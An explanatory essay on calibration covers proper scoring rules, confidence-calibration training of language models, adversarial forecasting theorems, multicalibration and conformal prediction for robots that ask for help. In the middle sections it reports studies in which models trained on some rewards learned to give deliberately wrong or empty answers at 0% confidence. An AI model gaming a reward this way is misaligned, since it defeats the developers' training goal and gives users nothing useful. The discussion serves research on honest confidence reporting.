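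We can also think of a score as a bet offered by the scorer. Imagine that the scorer sells tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true, with two tickets spread evenly over all the prices from zero to a dollar. By stating *p*, the agent buys everything priced below *p*. An agent with a credence of 70% expects to gain on whatever is priced below 70 cents and to lose on the rest, so it does best by stating 70%. If *y* is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the agent's profit is

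$$2\int_0^p (y-t)\,dt = 2py - p^2 = y - (p-y)^2.$$

The reward is *y* minus the Brier penalty, where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The scorer sets the prices of the bets before the agent picks which ones to take, so the agent has no reason to hide its credence. In a Dutch book, by contrast, a trader picks the bets after seeing the agent's prices.

### The accuracy argument for the axioms

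Scores also provide an argument for the probability axioms that doesn't involve betting. The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), objected that Dutch books give only a practical reason to be coherent. He argued that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate, because every incoherent set has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

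For example, the table compares the agent that gives 2% to "the deletion is wrong" and 90% to "the deletion is fine" with one that gives 6% and 94%. It shows the sum of each agent's two Brier penalties.

| | 2% and 90% | 6% and 94% |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion is wrong | 1.7704 | 1.7672 |
| The deletion is fine | 0.0104 | 0.0072 |

The coherent agent does better in both cases. In the geometry behind de Finetti's theorem, coherent credences form a solid and incoherent ones lie outside it. The point of the solid nearest to a set of incoherent credences is closer than they are to every possible outcome. The Brier score is proper, so a coherent agent's own credences give it the lowest penalty on average. No alternative can therefore have a lower penalty in every outcome.

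The main objection is that the result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we use plain distance instead of squared distance, the two agents in the table tie in both cases. With three possibilities, exactly one of them true, an incoherent agent can even score better than a coherent one by this measure. An agent that gives each possibility a probability of 1/3 is at a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, while an agent that gives all three 0% is at a distance of 1.

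Joyce set out conditions that a measure of accuracy should satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers now most commonly assume a strictly proper score, under which an agent expects the best score only if it reports its actual credences. The usual reason is that a coherent agent shouldn't expect other credences to be more accurate than its own. But someone who doubts the probability axioms has no obvious reason to want a measure that guarantees this. Like the Dutch book argument, the accuracy argument also doesn't determine which coherent credences an agent should have.

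### Grading that rewards guessing

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its penalty for each next word is the logarithmic score, which is a proper score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should therefore be fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, often makes calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found this when it compared the model before and after post-training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as evidence that calibration is eroded by standard reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

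Researchers had also begun asking models to state their confidence. Damani and colleagues recount that in 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. A year later, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Other researchers found that stated confidence was usually still too high.

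Even a calibrated model will give false answers if it always answers. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next example being new is roughly the share of the sample that appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a rare principled way to estimate the probability of unseen cases, but it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

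A model that doesn't know an answer should say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading discourages this. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know".

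They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, it expects to earn

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The deletion example fits the same formula. Compared with asking a human, a successful deletion saves 5 and a failed one loses a further 95. That is 19 times as much, and *t*/(1 − *t*) is 19 when *t* is 95%.

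The ideal deduction for an error would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because harm varies between users and applications. An announced threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be fair, since the model can adapt to it. But a single threshold tests only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, its stated confidence remained poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.31 on questions like those in training.

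A scorer can avoid this by using every threshold at once. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that adding up Kalai's rewards over all thresholds below the stated confidence gives a proper score that never favours a wrong answer. If the weight on threshold *t* is 2(1 − *t*), the sum is 1 − (1 − *p*)² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals both the profit from the tickets above and the reward Damani and colleagues chose.

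### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

In their method, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses where it might be wrong and states a confidence *p*. The reward is *y* − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is

$$q - \big[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\big] = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is greatest at *p* = *q*, where it equals *q*². With a 70% chance of being right, a model earns 0.49 on average by saying 70% and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Since *q*² increases with *q*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Accuracy and honesty therefore don't conflict.

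The Brier penalty alone does not reward a model for answering correctly. An answer given with an honest 70% confidence scores −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with a point added for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with honest confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberate error reported with 0% confidence gets 0. An honest answer has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict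 the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score did so almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

Tan and colleagues found such gaming on more realistic questions. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which may be missing. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

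| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes deliberate errors worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, so the proportional loss of accuracy is largest on hard questions. Models don't always learn to make deliberate errors, however. Doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, and Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA.

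The ordinary Brier reward does too little to discourage slight overconfidence in an agent with dangerous tools. Claiming 99% when the true chance of success is 90% reduces the expected reward by only 0.0081. In the deletion example, the same mistake leads the agent to act at an average loss of 10, when asking first would have meant a loss of 5. Tan and colleagues prove that developers can use any continuous, positive weighting of the thresholds with a finite total, so developers could put more weight near 95%. In nearly all of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards designed to discourage overconfidence reduced it.

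### Familiar questions and new datasets

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. They trained one comparison model for correctness alone. A second comparison paired that model with a separate classifier of the same size that estimated whether each answer was right.

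| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New datasets accuracy | New datasets calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On new datasets it still did better than the alternatives, but its average calibration error was large, at 0.21. Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 after training for correctness alone.

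The reward mattered more than the written analysis of doubts. Asking the correctness-only model for one lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the Brier reward skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The Brier-trained model's confidence was more coherent on familiar questions, with its probabilities for competing answers adding up to about 1 on HotpotQA but often to more than 1 elsewhere.

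In one example, the models were asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The model rewarded only for correctness gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier reward also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence and a note that the name was not well known in the field.

### What it doesn't know, or how hard the questions usually are?

Like the constant agent in the deletion example, a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing its doubtful answers from its reliable ones, so the Brier score is a better test. On ordinary HotpotQA, an agent that always gave 62% confidence would score about 0.235. The model trained with the Brier reward scored 0.21, so it had learned only slightly more than its average accuracy. On the version with missing paragraphs, the constant forecast would score 0.247 and the model scored 0.19, so the model had evidently learned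 to lower its confidence when it lacked the information it needed.

On the six new datasets, always stating the model's overall accuracy, 56%, as the confidence would give an average Brier score of 0.25. Using the model's accuracy on each dataset as the confidence for every question in it would give 0.17. The model scored 0.21, about halfway between the two. Its stated confidence carried some information about which questions were hard, but was less useful than knowing its accuracy on each dataset would have been.

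It was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as we would expect if it partly relied on the typical difficulty of its training questions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, 12% of its answers were right and its calibration error was 0.34, which implies an average confidence between about 22% and 46%. On CommonsenseQA, 91% were right and the error was 0.30, which implies an average confidence between about 61% and 79%. The correctness-only model had an error of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was nearly certain of every answer and 91% of them were right.

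*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Training it on mathematics with the same reward reduced calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14 on eight mathematics datasets, but only from 0.47 to 0.31 on eight general ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics dataset than on another, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

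They attribute this to the model's habits before training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model outputs, and the adjustment to each number is proportional to how often the model outputs it. A model that almost never outputs 20% therefore learns very slowly to do so when 20% would be right. They also report that the model didn't get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones during training. Their own results are less clear on this, since AUROC on the mathematics tests was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after training.

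Wang and colleagues added a preparatory stage to make low confidence more common. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question were right, the target was 70% for the right answers and 20% for the wrong ones, so the average across all the answers was still 40%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target.

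On the general datasets, this stage alone nearly halved the calibration error, from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.61. When reinforcement learning followed, the calibration error fell to 0.18 and AUROC rose to 0.71. The Brier score was then 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 the model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy. Without the preparatory stage, the score was 0.31. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes another extension, which also uses the confidence the model states about its reasoning.

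The reward favors a model that learns which questions it is likely to get right, rather than just its average accuracy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. If it can tell them apart and reports those chances as its confidence, its average reward is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it always says 50%. But training can only teach it to use signs of difficulty that occur in the training questions. For example, a model trained on HotpotQA can learn that a missing paragraph is an excellent sign of difficulty, but this won't help it on SimpleQA, which supplies no paragraphs.

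Damani and colleagues suggest that a wider range of training questions might teach the model more general signs that an answer is right or wrong. But every training question needs an answer that someone can mark. Nobody can mark in advance an answer about an unproved theorem or the first migration of a one-off system, so the model's confidence there depends on signs it learned from questions people could already answer.

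## A forecaster facing an adversary: calibration without assumptions about the world

Even after such training, a model can be badly miscalibrated on new kinds of question. Yet A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that if a coherent agent makes a forecast each day, sees the outcome and updates by Bayes' rule, it must be certain that it will end up calibrated. For example, if it forecasts a 70% chance of rain on an endless series of days, it must be certain that rain will fall on 70% of them in the limit.

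This follows from the daily difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) and the forecast. The forecast is the agent's credence in rain given everything it has seen, so by the agent's own credences each difference has an expected value of zero, whatever came before. The average difference over *n* days then has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*). For 10,000 days that limit is half a percentage point, and the agent's credence that the average will be 5 points or more from zero can be at most 1%.

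This argument uses only the agent's own credences, so the theorem describes what the agent expects rather than what will happen. Suppose an agent is certain that each deletion independently has a 2% chance of failing. It expects about 20 failures in 1,000 deletions. If 200 fail, it still expects about 20 failures in the next 1,000, because it ruled out every other failure rate at the start. Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster can't allow for the possibility of being miscalibrated, as a sensible one would.

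### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

In 1985 David Oakes and Mark Schervish described outcomes that keep any fixed forecasting rule from being calibrated. In the version in Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), it rains on exactly the days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. For example, a forecast of 30% is followed by rain and is off by 0.7, while a forecast of 80% is followed by a dry day and is off by 0.8.

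Learning from the record doesn't help the forecaster. A forecaster who notices that it always rains after a forecast of 30% may switch to 90%, but then the opponent keeps it dry. The opponent only has to know the forecaster's rule and the history, because these determine the next forecast. A coherent agent that updates by Bayes' rule also follows a fixed rule, so there is a sequence of weather on which its forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points every day. This sequence is consistent with Dawid's theorem only because the agent gave it a credence of zero.

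Real forecasts can produce a milder version of this even when nobody is trying to make them fail. If engineers inspect every deletion that an agent calls risky and fix the problems they find, most of those deletions will succeed.

### Drawing the forecast at random

Foster and Rakesh Vohra solved this problem in 1998 by randomising the forecasts. Each day the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible forecast, such as 0.4 to saying 30% and 0.6 to saying 50%, and then draws one. The opponent knows the method and every past forecast and outcome, but has to choose rain or dry before seeing the draw, so it can't tell whether the forecast will be below 50%.

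Let *n*(*p*) be the number of days with forecast *p*, and *m*(*p*) the number of those days on which it rained. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) defines the total error after *T* days as

$$\text{calerr}(T) = \sum_p |m(p) - p\,n(p)|.$$

Dividing the total error by *T* gives the expected calibration error from the first section, with one group for each forecast value. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can keep the total error, on average, to at most a constant times *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, whatever the opponent does. The average error per day therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

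Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, explains why a forecaster can be calibrated even against an adversary. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it could announce the true chance of rain each day and would end up calibrated. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if the forecaster can do well against each strategy when it knows that strategy in advance, it also has a randomised strategy that does equally well whichever one the opponent uses. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough for an error of at most 1/*N* per day, or 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

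The minimax argument shows that a good strategy exists without saying how to forecast. The method below follows a proof that Foster published in 1999. Divide the range from 0 to 100% into *N* equal bands and use the midpoint of each band as a forecast. With five bands, the forecasts are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Then, each day:

1. For each forecast, compare the number of rainy days that followed it with the range its band allows. After two forecasts of 50%, for example, the band from 40% to 60% allows between 0.8 and 1.2 rainy days.
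2. If any forecast is within its range, use it. Unused forecasts count as within range, and if there are several candidates, use the lowest.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. There is always such a pair, because the lowest band can't have too little rain and the highest can't have too much.
4. Draw one of the two at random, with chances inversely proportional to how far each is outside its range.

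Here are the first seven days against an opponent that makes it rain when it can foresee a forecast below 50% and keeps it dry when it can foresee a higher one.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Rainy days at this forecast | Distance outside its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | rain | 1 of 1 | 0.8 too many |
| 2 | 30% | rain | 1 of 1 | 0.6 too many |
| 3 | 50% | dry | 0 of 1 | 0.4 too few |
| 4 | 70% | dry | 0 of 1 | 0.6 too few |
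| 5 | 90% | dry | 0 of 1 | 0.8 too few |
| 6 | 50% (by a draw) | rain | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 50% | dry | 1 of 3 | 0.2 too few |

The opponent wins easily for five days. On day 6 every forecast is outside its range, so the forecaster chooses at random, forecasting 30% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. The opponent has to guess, and it picks rain. The draw is 50%, and the shortage of 0.4 disappears. If the draw had been 30%, the surplus of 0.6 would have grown to 1.2. On day 8 the forecaster will draw again, with probability 0.25 for 30% and 0.75 for 50%.

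The chances in step 4 make the opponent's choice irrelevant on average. Let *S* be the sum of the squared distances in the last column. Suppose the two neighbouring forecasts are at distances *E* and *E*′, have chances *q* and *q*′, and share the band edge *b*. If *y* is 1 for rain and 0 for dry, the expected increase in *S* is at most

$$2qE(y-b) + 2q'E'(b-y) + 1 = 1,$$

because step 4 makes *qE* equal to *q*′*E*′, so *y* cancels. On days without a draw, a distance of zero rises to at most 1. After *T* days the expected value of *S* is therefore at most *T*, and it follows that

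$$\mathbb{E}[\text{calerr}(T)] \le \sqrt{NT} + \frac{T}{2N}.$$

The second term accounts for the observed frequency, which can be half a band from the midpoint. Using about *T*<sup>1/3</sup> bands makes the total about 1.5 *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. The bound per day is then 0.15 with 10 bands and 1,000 days, and 0.015 with 100 bands and a million days.

### How fast can the error shrink?

Nobody improved on the exponent of 2/3 for over two decades, until Dagan and colleagues did so in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier*, though without saying by how much. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, give the first explicit figure, an exponent of 0.662942288. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) credits Dagan and colleagues with the best lower bound, which shows that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent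 below 0.54389. Ignoring constant factors, the total error over a million days is 10,000 under the classical bound, about 9,500 under the new explicit bound, and about 1,800 under the lower bound. The recent progress matters for the theory but would make little difference to a forecaster.

These proofs turn forecasting into a board game. Each cell in a row represents a small range of probabilities, and a plus or minus sign in it represents a surplus or shortage of rain after forecasts in that range. One player points to an empty cell, and the other must put a sign in it but may first remove any pluses to its right and any minuses to its left. Removing a sign corresponds to working off an old error. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 70%, and tomorrow's chance of rain is 60%, then forecasting 70% again reduces the surplus on average. The fewer signs the player who places them can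 leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee.

A forecaster can make faster progress under a more lenient measure of error called *smooth calibration*, in which a tiny change in a forecast has only a tiny effect on the error. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proved that a forecaster can keep this error to about √*T*, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proved that no forecaster can guarantee a better rate.

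Foster and Hart show that smooth calibration doesn't require randomness. A forecaster facing Oakes and Schervish's opponent could alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%. It would rain after every forecast of 49.9% and never after 50.1%, so the forecasts would be badly calibrated by the original measure. But anyone who treats the two forecasts as the same would see rain on half the days, which matches a forecast of about 50%. The impossibility result therefore depends on distinguishing between forecasts so close that the difference would affect few decisions.

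### Calibrated and ignorant

The method above uses no information about the weather, only its own record, so it would work equally well for rain, deletions or coin tosses. Calibration is therefore a weak test of knowledge. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out that the theorem lets an uninformed weather forecaster imitate an expert who knows the true process. Like the constant agent in the deletion example, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated if it rains every second day, although anyone who notices the pattern could predict each day exactly.

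A cleverer test of a single forecaster doesn't solve the problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that compare forecasts with outcomes. If a test is certain to pass an expert who gives the true probabilities, then a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass it, whatever the outcomes. Comparing two forecasters is more informative. If one says 20% and the other 60% on many of the same days, the weather on those days will show that at least one of them is wrong.

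The guarantee also concerns total error over many days, so one forecast hardly affects it. On day 1,001 of a long game, the forecaster could replace its forecast with any number and add at most 1 to the total. For a single day with a single band, the bound above is 1.5, which is uninformative because the error can't be more than 1. The guarantee is therefore no use to an agent about to run the first migration of a one-off system.

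The theorem makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, but it does assume that the forecaster sees the outcome each day. An agent often doesn't see the outcome. If it decides against a deletion, for example, it may never find out whether the deletion would have failed.

### Calibration within many groups

An agent can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on deletions in a live system, so it makes sense to ask for calibration within groups too. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) call a model consistent with a reference class if its average prediction in that class matches the observed frequency, up to a small error. This is Höltgen's broad form of calibration, applied to one set of cases. A model is *multicalibrated* for a collection of classes if it is consistent with all of them. The classes may overlap, and a class may depend on the model's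 own output, such as all cases to which it gives 20%.

This partly answers the reference class problem, because the model doesn't have to choose a single class. Roth and Tolbert discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he paid is 1% if we count him as a spectator, 90% as a former scout and 67% as a Canadian.

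Roth and Tolbert use the case to show that the classes conflict, but the three counts together imply that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did would be 11 different people, and only 10 paid. A model that matches all three counts exactly must therefore give Alfred a probability of 100%. This result depends on the particular numbers. If 20 people had paid in all, a model could give Alfred any probability from 0 to 100% and still match every count.

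Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018, together with a simple way to achieve it. Find a class where the average prediction is wrong, add the same correction to every prediction in that class, and repeat. If the class contains a share *μ* of all cases and its average was off by Δ, the correction lowers the model's Brier score by

$$\mu\,\Delta^2.$$

The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually end. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so checking a million classes instead of a thousand doubles that part of the requirement. The amount of data needed also grows as the rarest class gets rarer.

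This method, unlike the game against an opponent, assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same source. Roth and colleagues report that researchers achieved multicalibration against arbitrary sequences in 2022 and used related methods to adjust prediction sets, which list several possible answers instead of giving one probability.

In 1985 Dawid proved a more ambitious result. If two computable forecasters are each calibrated on every subsequence that a program can pick out, their forecasts must agree in the limit. But an agent only ever has a finite amount of data, and on any finite stretch the two forecasters can still differ substantially.

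### Two models that disagree

With limited data, developers can easily end up with two equally accurate models that disagree. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 deletions, 250 in each row below. Model A uses only the age of the storage volume, and model B uses only the team that owns it.

| Deletions | Model A | Model B | Actually failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old volume, test team | 10% | 10% | 4% |
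| Old volume, live team | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| New volume, test team | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| New volume, live team | 30% | 30% | 44% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.15. Deletion failed for 10% of the 500 old volumes and for 10% of the test team's volumes. Yet the models' predictions differ by 20 percentage points on half the deletions, which is easily enough to change whether an agent asks a human.

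Roth and colleagues use the disagreement as a new reference class. They collect the cases where the models' predictions differ by more than some tolerance, split them by which model is higher, and measure the actual frequency in each part. The models' average predictions differ in each part, so at least one average must differ from the measured frequency. The next step is to correct one model in one part, chosen to reduce the Brier score the most, and then check for disagreements again.

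In the example, B's prediction is higher than A's on the live team's old volumes. B predicts that 30% of them will fail, but 16% did. Lowering B's prediction there to 16% reduces its Brier score by 0.25 × 0.14², or 0.0049. The same correction applies to A on the test team's new volumes. The models now differ by 6 points on those two rows. If the tolerance is 5 points, that gap requires two more corrections, which bring both models' predictions to 16% on both rows and their Brier scores to 0.1442.

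The process always ends. Suppose the models differ by more than *ε* on a share *α* of the cases. One of the two parts contains at least *α*/2 of all cases, and the average prediction of at least one model there must be off by at least *ε*/2. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

The procedure needs rounding for its guarantees to hold on new data. With rounding, the number of corrections is at most 16 times the sum of the two starting Brier scores, divided by *αε*².

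Roth and Tolbert estimate that two models that start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 can be made to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, in 800 rounds with about 34,000 data points. These figures leave out constant factors, and the bound with its constants allows up to 25,600 rounds. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information each case includes. The data must not have been used to train the models, because they may already have fitted its quirks.

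The models can agree and still be inaccurate. They agreed from the start in the first and last rows of the table, so the procedure never checks those rows, and both models still predict 10% where 4% failed and 30% where 44% failed. The corrections also introduced an error, since model A's average prediction for old volumes was right before but is now 13%, when only 10% failed. If the developers also require both models to match the failure rates in the original classes (old, new, test and live), the only predictions that fit are 4%, 16%, 16% and 44%. So it is worth keeping the original classes in the collection when a disagreement adds new ones.

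Roth and colleagues accept that data can't reveal the true probability of a single event, if there is one. A world where every day has a 50% chance of rain looks the same as one where somebody chose the rainy days in advance by tossing a coin. But they claim that two people who share the data can't both keep models that disagree about many cases, unless they refuse to correct those models.

They also consider Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They answer that such people are rare enough for an institution to spend more time on each one or give them the benefit of the doubt. An agent could likewise send disputed deletions to a human. But the 1% applies only to the population that supplied the data. If the agent moves to a company where most deletions are of the disputed kind, the models will disagree about most of them. The 20 unusual deletions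 in the first section were only 2% of the 1,000, so two models could differ by any amount on all of them and still pass a test that ignores 5% of cases.

### Does an 8 mean the same for everyone?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibrating risk scores within groups does not make a score mean the same thing for members of each group, although writers on fairness often say it does. Her reason is that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, eight equally large groups of people all have a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of some outcome.

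| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, age and every combination of the two, since each row averages 80%. But it is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 means 80% if we consider only her race or age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Calibration by race and age doesn't tell us which number applies to her.

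Hu argues that adding more groups doesn't remove the difficulty, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, someone could define a group containing just the people it gets wrong. She adds that someone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up the frequency in that class and wouldn't need calibration, while someone who doesn't know it can't conclude that two equal scores mean the same thing.

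Hu argues that it is little comfort to Emily that calibration concerns the average member of a group, because an algorithm scores individual people. Hu also rejects the defence that calibration at least protects people from unfair treatment because of their group. Hu argues that someone who acts on Emily's score alone isn't treating her as a woman, as a white person or as a member of any other particular group, and that statistics alone can't show that a score is wrong because of one of her memberships.

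Roth and Tolbert don't address Hu, but their article seems to contain the best reply. They concede that no amount of data solves the problem for one individual, and they defend calibration as a property of a whole model. On this view, it is enough that anyone who can point to a large group for which the model's average is wrong can get the model corrected. An 8 doesn't have to mean the same thing for Emily as for everyone else. Roth and Tolbert also consider only groups that someone can pick out with limited data and computing. Before the outcomes are in, nobody can pick out the people the model gets wrong, so Hu's argument about perfect predictors has less force against their view.

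In Hu's example, correcting the original 80% score by sex gives women 67.5% and men 92.5%, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0156. But 80% was exactly right for Black women aged 35, so the correction makes their score 12.5 points too low. Checking that group as well would fix the error if the data included enough of its members. Hu is right that calibration within some groups doesn't settle what one person's score means. The reply gives up that goal for a more modest one that developers can check.

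### When the group is empty

Roth and Tolbert note that no past case is identical to the new one in every way. A class with no past cases has no observed frequency to compare with a prediction, so a model can be multicalibrated whatever it predicts for that class.

The standard weakens well before a class is empty, because Roth and colleagues allow a larger error in smaller classes, where there is less data to measure it. The squared gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency may be as large as a constant divided by the class's share of all cases. If developers set the constant to allow a gap of 5 percentage points in a class with a fifth of all cases, it also allows a gap of about 16 points in a class with 2% of the cases, and any gap at all in a class with one case in 2,000.

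The first migration of a one-off system also belongs to larger classes, such as all jobs that use the same cloud provider. But calibration on these classes constrains only the average prediction. In a class of 1,000 jobs, changing one prediction from 2% to 100% moves the average by about a tenth of a percentage point. The agent's prediction for the migration therefore depends almost entirely on how its model extrapolates from other jobs. If two reconciled models give very different predictions, the agent has a good reason to ask a human. It learns much less when they agree, because both models may have extrapolated from the same data in the same way.

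## A robot that asks for help: error guarantees from past cases and their limits

An agent that asks a human for help when it is unsure needs a rule for how confident it must be to act without asking. Suppose a kitchen robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees one metal bowl and one plastic bowl. The language model that plans its actions can give a confidence for each bowl, but these confidences may be badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses past cases to turn them into a guaranteed error rate.

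In KnowNo, the model writes four different options for the next action. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence. KnowNo then drops the options whose confidence is too low. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose among those that remain.

### From 19 past cases to a threshold

The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s. Suppose the error target is 10% and somebody has recorded the right action for 19 past instructions.

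1. Score each past case as 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. With *n* past cases and an error target of *α*, the position is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, which here is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
3. In the new case, score every option in the same way and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

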